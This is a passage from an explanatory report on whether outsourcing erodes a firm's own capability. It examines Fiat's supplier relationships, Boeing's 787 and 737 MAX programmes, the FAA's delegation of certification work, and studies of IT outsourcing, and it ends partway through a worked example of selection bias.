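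The evidence for the original loss is stronger. Interviews began while Fiat was still expanding its outsourcing, and people at both Fiat and its suppliers described the same gaps in knowledge. Purchasing managers admitted in 2008 that when suppliers were supposed to share the design work, "we didn't know what to ask for and what to verify". Their account still calls for some caution, because by 2008 the engineers had won their dispute with purchasing and the new leadership had reason to think badly of the old strategy.

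The most convincing sign of recovery comes from Fiat's suppliers, who told Whitford and Zirpoli that it had become harder to exploit gaps in Fiat's knowledge when they bid for work. They had little to gain by saying so. Most supported the new approach, though cautiously. The day after one supplier signed an agreement with Fiat to standardise an expensive component across seven models, he received a letter demanding lower prices on the parts he already supplied.

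The template system suited Fiat because car parts interact strongly, the industry had few standard connections between them, and Fiat could spread the cost of a template over several later models. Zirpoli and Becker don't claim that it would work everywhere. It can leave later models with outdated components, especially where technology changes quickly. A company that develops a completely new product only once every fifteen years or so would have few chances to practise and few later models to share the cost.

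## What happened when Boeing outsourced the design of the 787?

Aircraft makers rarely design a completely new product. Boeing delivered its first 777 in 1995 and its next all-new airliner, the 787 Dreamliner, in 2011. Boeing left much of the 787's detailed design to suppliers, as Fiat had done with its cars, and the aircraft arrived more than three years late and billions of dollars over budget. A Boeing engineer had predicted several of the problems in 2001.

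### A warning from inside the company

John Hart-Smith, an expert on aircraft structures, presented *Out-Sourced Profits* at an internal Boeing symposium in February 2001. He objected to a financial measure called return on net assets (RONA), which divides a company's profit by the value of its factories, machines and other assets. A company can raise this ratio by earning more or by owning less. Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million a year on assets of $1 billion, a return of 10 per cent. It sells a factory worth $400 million, pays the proceeds to its shareholders and buys the same parts from the new owner. Even if its profit falls to $80 million, its return rises to 13.3 per cent, so its managers appear to be doing better.

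Hart-Smith thought ordinary accounting made this worse. Outsourcing creates new tasks for the client, such as writing specifications, inspecting the supplier's factory and reworking parts that don't fit. Accountants record these costs as overhead on the work that remains in-house. That work then looks expensive, so managers outsource more of it, and the overhead falls on even less work. Singh and Zack worried about costs that nobody counts, whereas Hart-Smith complained that companies count these costs but charge them to the wrong work.

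Hart-Smith also argued that suppliers get the best business. Airlines negotiate hard over the price of a new aircraft, but they can't shop around for spare parts, and an aircraft waiting for a part earns nothing. Suppliers therefore often ask for the sole right to sell the spares. They also run little risk, because the main manufacturer can't let the only maker of a part fail. It will send engineers to help and, if that isn't enough, will probably buy the supplier. The main manufacturer is left with final assembly, one of the least profitable jobs in the industry. Hart-Smith pointed out that a 5 per cent profit on a quarter of the work is worth more than a 15 per cent profit on a fiftieth of it. On a $100 million aircraft, that is $1.25 million against $300,000.

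Hart-Smith's main precedent was the DC-10, a wide-body airliner from the early 1970s. Its maker, Douglas, had built the earlier DC-8 almost entirely at Long Beach but outsourced much of the DC-10. By his account, the suppliers made all the profits while Douglas paid for the cost overruns and was left without enough money to develop new aircraft. When the company later lengthened the DC-10 to make the MD-11, it inserted two short fuselage sections, which added unnecessary joints. Extending the existing sections would have been simpler but would have required renegotiating a supplier's contract.

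Hart-Smith had worked at Douglas and knew the case well, but he gives no financial accounts for checking who made the profits. The DC-10 also shared a limited market with Lockheed's L-1011, which would have hurt Douglas however it had divided the work.

Hart-Smith's paper is mostly about money, but he also warned about losing skills. An outside supplier needs a more complete specification than an in-house department does, and he asked where a company would find people to write it once it had no production for them to learn from. He recommended keeping enough manufacturing in-house to train future engineers, even if that meant taking on unrelated work. One German aerospace factory already looked for work in other industries because the market for space structures was too small to keep its specialists busy. Hart-Smith supported outsourcing to a specialist with better machines and spare capacity,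 but never merely because wages were temporarily lower.

Boeing's staff e-mailed the paper around the company and pinned it up in factories, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). An analyst at Deutsche Bank called it "more of a rant than anything". Boeing wouldn't respond to it directly, but a vice president explained the company's strategy. Foreign customers bought 70 per cent of Boeing's products, and some demanded a share of the work in return. He said that Boeing would keep its core intellectual capabilities and protect its role as a large-scale systems integrator, the firm that makes everyone else's parts work together. He and Hart-Smith agreed that Boeing needed this ability, but disagreed about whether it could keep it without doing much of the design and production itself.

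### Suppliers take over the drawings

Before the 787, Boeing already outsourced about 64 per cent of the work on its aircraft by value, roughly half of that for the engines. *Boeing's Behavior in a Liberalized Marketplace* (Mseitif, 2014) puts the figure for the 787 at 70 per cent. The two percentages may not count exactly the same things, but they suggest that the kind of outsourcing changed more than the amount.

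For earlier aircraft, Boeing drew detailed blueprints and suppliers built parts to match. For the 787, it gave suppliers looser specifications and they drew the blueprints. Mike Bair, a former head of the programme, acknowledged in 2007 that some suppliers had passed the engineering on to their own subcontractors. *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, a 2011 Los Angeles Times column, reports Airbus's claim that at least one major supplier had no engineering department when it won its contract. Airbus, as Boeing's rival, had an obvious interest in making that claim.

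Suppliers also did more of the assembly. The trade publication AIN (2006) reported that Global Aeronautica would join a fuselage section from Japan to one from Italy, and add a centre wing box from another Japanese firm, before Boeing received any of them. Spirit, in Wichita, would send the nose complete with its landing gear and all its systems. About fifty partners in eleven countries took part, and Boeing planned to assemble their finished sections in three days.

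The partners were also supposed to share the financial risk. They paid for much of the development and for new factories, and expected to earn the money back as the aircraft sold. This let Boeing launch the 787 with less of its own money, and it expected to need half as many engineers as on the 777.

Boeing did make some plans for managing the outsourced work. In *787 Dreamliner*, Jenks (2008) describes teams that wrote the initial contracts, checked compliance with export rules and coordinated decisions about processes and tools. Jenks was the Boeing vice president in charge of development, and he was writing for an engineering congress that had given the programme an award. The programme was already running late when he wrote the paper.

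### Late sections and a billion-dollar rescue

Boeing had once expected to deliver the first 787 by May 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing delivers first 787 Dreamliner to All Nippon Airways* (2011), but it didn't complete the contractual delivery until 25 September 2011 (Boeing, 2011). Some sections didn't fit together when they arrived, and some suppliers fell so far behind that Boeing couldn't assemble the aircraft in the right order. One of these late suppliers was Vought, a Dallas company that had built a new factory in South Carolina to make the rear fuselage. In 2009 Boeing spent about $1 billion in cash and credit to take over that factory. Hart-Smith had predicted that a manufacturer would have to do this when a supplier was failing.

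Estimates of the overrun are rough. Mseitif reports that analysts expected development to cost $5.8 billion, but it cost more than $15 billion. The International Business Times' *Boeing 787 Dreamliner Delivered* cites a Seattle Times estimate that Boeing had spent about $32 billion by the first delivery, half of it on development. The two development figures are fairly close and imply an overrun of around $10 billion. We can't tell from this overrun how much outsourcing cost, because it also includes the cost of learning to work with new materials and the effects of a two-month machinists' strike in 2008.

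In January 2011 Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told students at Seattle University that the company had given work to firms with no experience of the technology and "then we didn't provide the oversight that was necessary". He said that recovering had cost far more than keeping the key technologies closer to home would have. He concluded that Boeing needed to know how to do every major system better than its suppliers did. A Seattle Times article, copied in a forum thread called *Boeing outsourcing the 787 cost us between 12-18 billion*, reports that he partly blamed the pursuit of return on net assets (RONA) and called Hart-Smith's paper "pretty prescient".

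Executives seldom volunteer criticism of their own company, so Albaugh's admission deserves some weight. It deserves slightly less because he was criticising a strategy his predecessors chose before he took over the division.

### Had Boeing lost the skill, or failed to use it?

Boeing's difficulties with the 787 came too early to be explained by skills its engineers lost through outsourcing that aircraft's design. Fiat's engineers lost their knowledge over several years and several models, whereas the 787 was the first aircraft Boeing developed in this way. Boeing's engineers had designed the 777 about a decade earlier, and Hart-Smith himself was working on the new aircraft's structure in 2003. Earlier outsourcing might have eroded their skills, but nobody seems to have measured what Boeing's engineers knew in 2004, as Takeishi did for the Japanese carmakers.

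Some of the trouble came from the new technology rather than from any loss of skill. Boeing built the 787 largely from carbon-fibre composites, which no manufacturer had used on this scale in a large airliner, so Boeing had no such experience to lose. Outsourcing may still have contributed. Takeishi found that a carmaker's knowledge of a component mattered most when the technology was new to the supplier, and Albaugh described the 787's suppliers as working with technology that was new to them. A firm also loses much of its chance to learn about a new material if other firms make most of the parts.

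The contracts are another possible cause. Risk-sharing works badly when one partner can hold up all the others. Suppose each of fifty partners independently has a 98 per cent chance of delivering on time. The chance that all fifty are on time is only about 36 per cent (0.98^50). A late partner loses some money, but Boeing has a factory full of unfinished aircraft and forty-nine other partners waiting to be paid. Boeing then has to rescue the late partner, and so takes back the risk it thought it had shared. This could happen even to a client that understood every part perfectly. Fifty departments inside Boeing could also be late, but managers could move engineers between them without renegotiating contracts.

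Suppliers had apparently noticed the difficulty with such contracts too. When McDonnell Douglas was planning the MD-12 airliner, nearly all the potential suppliers said they would rather be ordinary subcontractors than risk-sharing partners. Hart-Smith wondered whether the suppliers understood profit and risk better than the manufacturer did.

A third explanation is that Boeing still had the skills but couldn't see what its suppliers were doing. This fits how it recovered. Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, report that Boeing brought some of its own and its partners' staff to work in the same place, set up a central support centre, took back some of the suppliers' activities and used its bargaining power to push changes through. Boeing wanted to see what each partner was doing and who knew what, and to give partners a reason to share that information.

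The support centre opened in December 2008 above the assembly line in Everett, near Seattle. *Boeing's integration center helps keep the Dreamliner on track* (Dunlop, 2009) describes it as a kind of mission control that dealt with problems across a supply chain working around the clock. A centre like this is only useful to people who can understand the problems that reach it. If a supplier in Italy reports that a panel is out of shape, somebody in Everett has to know whether the next section can tolerate it. Fiat's engineers also had access to their suppliers, but many of them didn't know what to ask. Boeing recovered by watching its suppliers more closely, which suggests that it still had a good many people who knew what to ask.

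Taking work back is weaker evidence of Boeing's own skill, because Boeing bought Vought's factory along with its workers. Owning the factory also didn't solve every problem. According to Mseitif, machinists in Everett were still receiving fuselages from Boeing's South Carolina operation with wiring and hydraulic lines missing in early 2014, more than four years after the purchase.

The finished aircraft doesn't settle the matter either. In February 2013, shortly after US regulators had grounded the whole fleet because of battery fires, some Boeing engineers blamed poor components from subcontractors who worked largely without the company's oversight. Another engineer said the 787 had about as many faults as the 777 had, although more of them were electrical. Daily Kos' *Seattle Times reports that Boeing Engineers blame outsourcing lax oversight* quotes both comments from a Seattle Times report.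 When a whistleblower later told the US Senate that small gaps in the fuselage could cause a catastrophe, Hart-Smith defended the aircraft, because his criticism had been of the way Boeing ran its business, as Gates reports in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*.

The 787 is therefore a better example of failed supervision than of lost capability. Boeing seems to have assumed that suppliers who did more of the design would need less supervision, when they needed more. Some loss of in-house skill, particularly in writing specifications, may have contributed, but Fiat is a much stronger example of that loss.

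### Wichita, sold and bought back

Hart-Smith's paper describes a small success at Boeing's factory in Wichita, Kansas. The factory used to send the fuselage of the 737, Boeing's smaller airliner, to Seattle in three pieces, which never quite lined up. When Boeing made Wichita responsible for joining the pieces, it also redesigned the joints, using adjustable panels to fill the gaps. Hart-Smith wanted this kind of redesign to happen more often when work is reassigned, because a design that suits one division of the work may not suit another.

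Boeing sold the business in 2005, and it became Spirit AeroSystems. A sale like this improves RONA, but that doesn't establish why Boeing made it. Spirit grew into Boeing's largest supplier and also made parts for Airbus. Twenty years after the sale, Boeing was again supporting a supplier it couldn't allow to fail. Spirit lost money on several aircraft, including the 737 and the 787, and Boeing agreed to advance it up to $350 million, according to CAPA's *Boeing expects negative profit margin for 2026 following Spirit AeroSystems acquisition*.

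Boeing completed the repurchase of Spirit AeroSystems on 8 December 2025, nearly two years after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *Boeing Completes Acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems with IP Divestiture*, puts the price at $4.7 billion, or $8.3 billion including assumed debt. Boeing couldn't simply reverse the 2005 sale, because Airbus, its main competitor, now depended on Spirit too. According to a notice from the FTC, the US competition regulator alleged that Boeing would be able to raise Airbus's costs, and required Boeing to give up significant parts of the business. Airbus took over work on its own aircraft at sites in Northern Ireland, Scotland, Morocco and elsewhere, and received $439 million in compensation, according to Airbus (2025).

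Boeing (2025) announced that about 15,000 people from Spirit's commercial and aftermarket operations were beginning to join the company. The deal also brought Boeing's largest supplier of spare parts in-house, along with some of the business that Hart-Smith had warned manufacturers against giving away. In January 2026 Boeing agreed a contract with about 1,600 of Spirit's former white-collar staff, and 85 per cent of those who voted approved it, according to TradingPedia's *Boeing Strikes Labor Deal With Former Spirit Aero Staff* (2026). Engineering News-Record reports in *Boeing Plans $1B Investment in New Buildings and Renovations in Wichita, Kan* that Boeing also plans to spend $1 billion over three years on buildings, training and production systems in Wichita.

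A Boeing executive said in 2026 that defects from Spirit had fallen by about 60 per cent, according to Ryan in *Boeing Reports Supply Chain Quality Improvements*. But he was counting from the introduction of extra inspections, not from the purchase, so the inspections may explain more of the drop than the change of ownership. Boeing has also raised its estimate of the burden of the customer contracts it inherited, according to Boese (2026) in *Boeing rechnet mit deutlich höheren Kosten für Spirit-Übernahme* ("Boeing Expects Much Higher Costs for the Spirit Takeover"). The estimate, which is still provisional, is now $1.52 billion, up $455 million, or 43 per cent, from the one made just after the deal closed.

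Boeing has also chosen Sean Black, a former head of its Wichita operation, to lead work on the production system for its next new airplane, according to *Boeing's former Wichita chief to play a critical role*, by Ostrower and Johnsson.

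## What part did outsourcing play in the 737 MAX failures?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Many people blamed outsourcing, but they meant different things by it. Some meant that badly paid contractors had written the fatal software, others that Boeing hadn't checked what its suppliers delivered, and others that the US government had left Boeing to inspect its own aircraft. Official reports offer almost no support for blaming the contractors, some for blaming Boeing's checks on its suppliers, and a good deal for blaming the government's reliance on Boeing.

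The most detailed of these reports is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on an 18-month investigation and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is harsh, but its accounts of who decided what rely largely on the companies' own documents, which are harder to dismiss.

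### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, appears too high. At too high an angle, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them.

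On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished, miscalibrated sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the sensor's false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a new crew took off without knowing they had been used. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. In Ethiopia the following March, another sensor failed shortly after take-off, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight.

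Boeing specified MCAS, and the House committee traces the system's most dangerous features to decisions inside the company. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In March 2016 the two managers in charge of the MAX approved a change that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing also expected pilots to correct any malfunction quickly, and federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result "catastrophic".

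A programmer who implemented these decisions perfectly would still have produced a dangerous system. Boeing's later corrections also fit this explanation, because they changed what MCAS is allowed to do. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Software Update*, MCAS now moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle rises too high, and never so far that the pilots can't counteract it by pulling back on the control column.

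### The $9-an-hour engineers

In June 2019 Bloomberg reported that Boeing and its suppliers had laid off experienced engineers and given work on the MAX's software to contractors, some of whom earned as little as $9 an hour. The report, reprinted by ThePrint as *Boeing engineers blame cheap Indian software for 737 Max problems*, named two Indian companies, HCL Technologies and Cyient. Mark Rabin, a former Boeing software engineer who had worked in a MAX flight-test group, said outsourcing was far less efficient than having Boeing's engineers write the code, because contractors' code often went back and forth many times before it was right.

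HCL denied any link to the MAX's problems. Boeing said that neither HCL nor Cyient had worked on MCAS or on a faulty cockpit warning, according to *If Boeing Wasn't in Enough Hot Water* in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet. AVweb's *Boeing Outsourced Coding for $9 an Hour* also reports that the subcontractors did not work on MCAS. Boeing had an obvious interest in denying their involvement, but the evidence in Bloomberg's report doesn't contradict the denial. That evidence came from résumés on social media, which NBC DFW's *Boeing Increasingly Relied on Outsourced $9-an-hour Engineers to Test Software* describes. HCL's engineers had helped develop and test the MAX's flight displays, and Cyient's had handled software for flight-test equipment.

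The denials don't establish who wrote the code for MCAS. But because the fatal flaws were in Boeing's design, knowing who wrote it would do little to explain the crashes.

Rabin's complaint may even be mild evidence that Boeing had kept some in-house capability. If faulty code went back to the contractors many times, somebody was reading it and could tell it was wrong. The checking may have used up the money Boeing saved on wages. But low wages may not have been its only motive for outsourcing. NBC DFW points out that Boeing also won large orders from India, including one worth $22 billion from the airline SpiceJet. Giving work to a country's engineers may have helped Boeing sell aircraft there, as with the foreign partners on the 787.

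### An alert that most aircraft didn't have

The faulty warning mentioned in Boeing's denial was the angle-of-attack disagree alert. It should appear on the pilots' display when the readings from the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had made it a standard feature of the 737 in 2006. Airlines could also buy an indicator, a small dial that shows the angle itself, but fewer than 20 per cent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had one.

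Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, wrote the alert's software to Boeing's specification. The House committee reconstructed what happened from both companies' records and a letter from Collins's lawyer.

| Date | What the companies did | Did the alert need the optional indicator? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Boeing and Collins reviewed the software, and Boeing required a link to the indicator | Yes |
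| June 2014 | Collins noticed that the written requirements didn't mention a link, and asked Boeing to clarify | Unclear |
| November 2014 | Boeing answered that there should be no link | No |
| January to April 2015 | Collins delivered versions without the link | No |
| July 2015 | Collins corrected a different fault, and Boeing tested and accepted the result | Yes |
| August 2017 | Boeing discovered the mistake | Yes |

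The other fault concerned a "fail flag", which appears when a sensor gives no valid reading. Boeing noticed that the disagree alert could appear at the same time, even though a valid reading can't be meaningfully compared with an invalid one. Collins changed the software to show the alert only if the indicator was also on the display. This fixed the fault but also disabled the alert on every aircraft without an indicator.

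Boeing repeated its test of the fail flag, found that the problem was gone, and closed its report on 29 July 2015. It evidently didn't check whether the alert still worked on an aircraft without the indicator. Programmers call this regression testing, which means checking that a change hasn't broken things that used to work. In 2012 Boeing had cut 2,000 hours of regression testing on the MAX's electronics to save money. Nobody has shown that those hours would have included the right test, but the cut reduced the kind of work that might have caught the mistake.

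Boeing therefore failed to check its supplier's software properly, but it is less clear that its staff lacked the knowledge to do so. Its specification was incomplete, as Fiat's often were, and in this case the supplier, Collins, noticed the gap. But Boeing's engineers were able to answer when Collins asked about it, and they found the fault themselves two years later. An ordinary lapse in testing explains the failure at least as well as a loss of skill does.

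Boeing's handling of the missing alert after August 2017 had little to do with skill. The company decided that the alert's absence didn't affect safety and postponed the correction until 2020. In October 2017 an employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. A manual it produced for Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working. Boeing informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, only after the crash, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

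In May 2019 Boeing stated that "the software delivered to Boeing" had linked the alert to the indicator (ASDNews, 2019). This was true but misleading, because Collins had made the change to correct a fault that Boeing reported, and Boeing had tested and approved it.

A working alert might have prevented the Lion Air crash. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert wasn't critical to safety, because pilots have no specific procedure to follow when it appears. The House committee counts the lack of a working alert as one of three missed chances to find the bad sensor. The other two were the tests at the Florida repair shop that refurbished the sensor and the tests when it was installed in Denpasar. The crew who flew the aircraft safely to Jakarta could plausibly have seen the alert and reported it to the mechanics, but this is uncertain because their captain left other important details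 out of the log.

### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

A manufacturer must show that a new aircraft meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The law allows the FAA to delegate much of this work to qualified people in the industry, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. The FAA faces the same problem as any client that outsources work, because it remains responsible for a decision that other people have largely prepared. The arrangement isn't quite outsourcing, though, since the FAA doesn't pay for the work and the manufacturer is judging its own product.

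The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who reported to a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company such as Boeing chooses and manages its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had around 45 employees, including 24 engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer. Boeing's managers relayed questions and concerns between the two groups. The FAA wanted this arrangement partly so that its experts would have fewer inquiries to answer.

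The FAA was meant to delegate the review of routine, low-risk designs and to review anything new or critical itself, but on the MAX it delegated much more. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. The FAA at first kept the review of safety documents on MCAS for itself, but later delegated that too.

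An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the effect in 2019. According to the House committee, the panel concluded that the FAA's engineers "may not have had the technical insight, due to lack of involvement", to assess whether the design met the rules. The panel also thought the office might have too few experienced people. Some engineers were new and knew little about certifying aircraft. This closely resembles the case of Fiat, where people who no longer did the design work had trouble judging it.

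But the same panel found that the FAA's technical staff would probably have recognised the danger of MCAS if they had known the details, which suggests that they still had useful skills but lacked information. FAA managers also overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favour in at least two disputes, over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Those experts understood the designs well enough to object, and more expertise would not have helped if managers ignored it.

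In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated work inappropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to a knife fight in which the FAA's side had toy weapons. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

Boeing's representatives knew more about the MAX than the FAA's engineers did, but in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee documented four cases in which representatives knew of problems or important decisions and didn't tell the FAA, though not all of these broke the rules. In one, a representative agreed that Boeing could postpone repairing the disagree alert.

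The Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in February 2021. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that weak guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* quotes the auditors' finding that Boeing's delegated staff were not "adequately independent" of the company. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general doubted that the FAA could reliably identify the next serious risk at Boeing, even after the reforms it had begun. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

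Congress also ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety procedures from 2009 onwards. The panel reported in February 2024 and found Boeing's efforts to build a safety culture "inadequate and confusing", according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its representatives. But it could still retaliate against them through their pay or the order of layoffs, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the findings, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The panel addressed 44 of its 53 recommendations to Boeing, seven to the FAA alone and two to both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The review therefore adds more evidence about the representatives' independence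 than about the FAA's technical skill.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the accident renewed the argument about outsourcing because a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had built the fuselage. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* (2024) notes that an FAA expert panel had been reviewing Boeing's safety management before the accident.

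In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported that the fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory with faulty rivets next to the plug. Boeing's workers opened the plug so that the rivets could be repaired, then closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. They did not record that they had opened it, so no inspector knew to check it. The board blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to follow the company's procedure for removing parts. It also criticised the FAA's oversight.

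Outsourcing explains why the rivets needed repair, but Boeing's own employees, working in its own factory, did the work that made the accident potentially fatal. A company can evidently lose control of work it keeps in-house, so the door plug accident is poor evidence that outsourcing erodes a firm's in-house capability. It does support the related idea that employing people is not enough if they haven't learned the job.

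### Lost skill, pressure or concealment?

Boeing made some of its worst decisions on the MAX despite having the skills it needed. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a calculated estimate that can be compared with the measured speed. Boeing already had this on the 787, so it knew how to build it. Managers refused because of the cost, and because the change might have forced airlines to train pilots in a simulator, which Boeing had resolved to avoid. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the House committee concluded that everyone working on the MAX could see the schedule pressure.

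Other failures involved concealment. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In 2016, within hours of approving a more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, but the removal left pilots unaware that MCAS existed. Boeing also kept delivering aircraft without a working alert when it knew about the fault.

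The clearest loss of capability was at the FAA, whose engineers were too little involved in the MAX to judge it well. The factory workers were also poorly trained, but outsourcing didn't cause that. A Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) memo on the FAA's oversight of Boeing also attributes some rule violations to an employee's "lack of competence".

The approval of MCAS is harder to classify. According to the House committee, the MAX's chief project engineer approved it without fully understanding it. He may have lacked the knowledge to ask the right questions, or had the knowledge but too little time. The missed test of the disagree alert could have the same two explanations.

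The FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS also had more than one cause. Boeing concealed information, and the FAA's lack of involvement in the design made that easier. FAA engineers who had followed the design closely would probably have heard about the 2016 change while Boeing was working on it, but the FAA depended on Boeing to mention it.

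## Do firms that outsource IT lose capability on average?

The histories of Fiat and Boeing show that outsourcing can weaken a client, but not how often it does. Researchers have compared many firms that outsource to different degrees, and most of these comparisons point to some loss of capability. But few of the comparisons concern IT, and most can't rule out that firms outsourced work they were already bad at, so they don't reliably show how large the loss is.

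In-house capability is also hard to measure. A researcher can count a firm's programmers but can't easily test whether they could take over a supplier's system. Most studies therefore rely on managers' assessments of their firm's skills, or on some result that depends on those skills. But managers may not know what their staff have forgotten, and results depend on many things besides skill.

### Banks that bought internet technology

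When banks began to use the internet, some relied on outside suppliers much more than others. Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, used a survey and archival data to compare these banks. She studied their integrative capability, which is a firm's ability to fit outside technology into its own processes and build on it. For example, almost any bank could buy a program that shows customers their balance on a web page. But connecting that program to the loan department, so that a clerk can see last night's applications in the morning, takes people who understand both the program and the bank.

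Banks that outsourced more had weaker integrative capability and did worse in the market. Weigelt attributes this to less practice with the technology, less internal investment in it and less use of tacit knowledge. The harm was smaller for banks that had experience with earlier, related technology, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity. For example, a bank whose staff had already run a telephone banking system would have had a better idea of what to ask an internet banking supplier for.

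Internet banking was new, however, so these banks had little skill in running it to lose, whereas Fiat's engineers lost skill they already had. Weigelt's results are therefore better evidence that outsourcing keeps firms from learning new skills than that it makes them lose existing ones. The difference matters to a bank that wants to take the work back, because it has no former experts to rehire.

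Outsourcing can also make a new technology cheaper to run but make it harder for the firm to adapt as the technology changes, Weigelt and Sarkar argue in *Performance implications of outsourcing for technological innovations* (2012). They looked at firms that outsource while a technology is still emerging. They argue that firms manage adaptation better themselves because its problems differ in complexity and structure from those of efficiency. A supplier that runs the same login page for fifty banks can probably do it for less than any of them could. But if one bank wants customers to log in with a fingerprint, it may have to wait until the other banks want this too.

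The trade-off was milder for firms that were good at solving complex problems, which suggests that skill matters. But slow adaptation isn't always a sign of lost skill. The bank that wants fingerprints may have engineers who know exactly what to change, but a contract that prevents it.

### What clients lose when they outsource

Handley (2012) studied capability loss more directly, in 198 outsourcing cases. These included manufacturing as well as business processes, so his results aren't specific to IT. He started from the observation that clients seeking large savings often dispose of the resources that used to do the work, and can lose a good deal of operational skill as a result.

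Clients that had evaluated their capabilities poorly before outsourcing tended to lose more of them. Clients that lost more tended to get worse results from outsourcing, and the loss also made it harder for them to build committed, cooperative relationships with their suppliers. Good relationships improve results, so losing capability seems to do harm both by worsening the client's decisions about the work and by making it a worse partner. For instance, an engineer who no longer understands a supplier's problem may mistake an honest explanation for an excuse.

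All 198 cases in Handley's study involved outsourcing, so the results can't show whether clients lose more skill than firms that keep their work in-house. They do show that some clients lose more than others, so outsourcing doesn't automatically lead to a large loss.

Some of the link between capability loss and poor results may come from hindsight. In related work, Handley and his colleagues also used data on 198 cases, which they collected from the executives and managers responsible for them. If the same people rated capability loss, those whose contracts had gone badly were probably more likely to notice, or to claim, that the company gave away too much skill. The supplier's engineers could have offered a second opinion, as they did in Takeishi's study of Japanese carmakers.

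In a later study, *How Governance Misalignment and Outsourcing Capability Impact Performance* (2017), Handley compared 172 outsourced processes with 156 that firms had kept in-house. Outsourcing worked better for clients that had retained technical expertise, and for those with established routines for managing what they knew about outsourcing. He also tested a standard economic theory that uses the costs of contracting to predict which processes a firm should outsource. Processes did worse when firms went against the theory's predictions. But Handley concluded that the right choice depends partly on the firm, so a process that one company can safely outsource may be better kept in-house at another with fewer experts.

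This supports the idea of retained capability, though well-managed companies may simply be better both at keeping experts and at choosing suppliers.

### When firms outsource their weakest departments

The banks in Weigelt's study chose how much to outsource, as did the firms in all the other studies, which creates a selection problem. A company with a poor IT department has more reason to outsource it than a company with a good one. If many companies outsource for this reason, those that outsource will have weaker skills afterwards even if outsourcing did no harm.

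An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose we score the IT skills of 100 companies. Fifty have strong departments that score 80, and fifty have weak ones that score 40. Outsourcing lowers any company's score by exactly 5 points. Ten of the strong companies outsource, and so do forty of the weak ones.

| | Companies that outsource | Companies that keep IT in house |
|---|---|---|
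| Strong departments (80 before) | 10 companies, now scoring 75 | 40 companies, still scoring 80 |
| Weak departments (40 before) | 40 companies, now scoring 35 | 10 companies, still scoring 40 |
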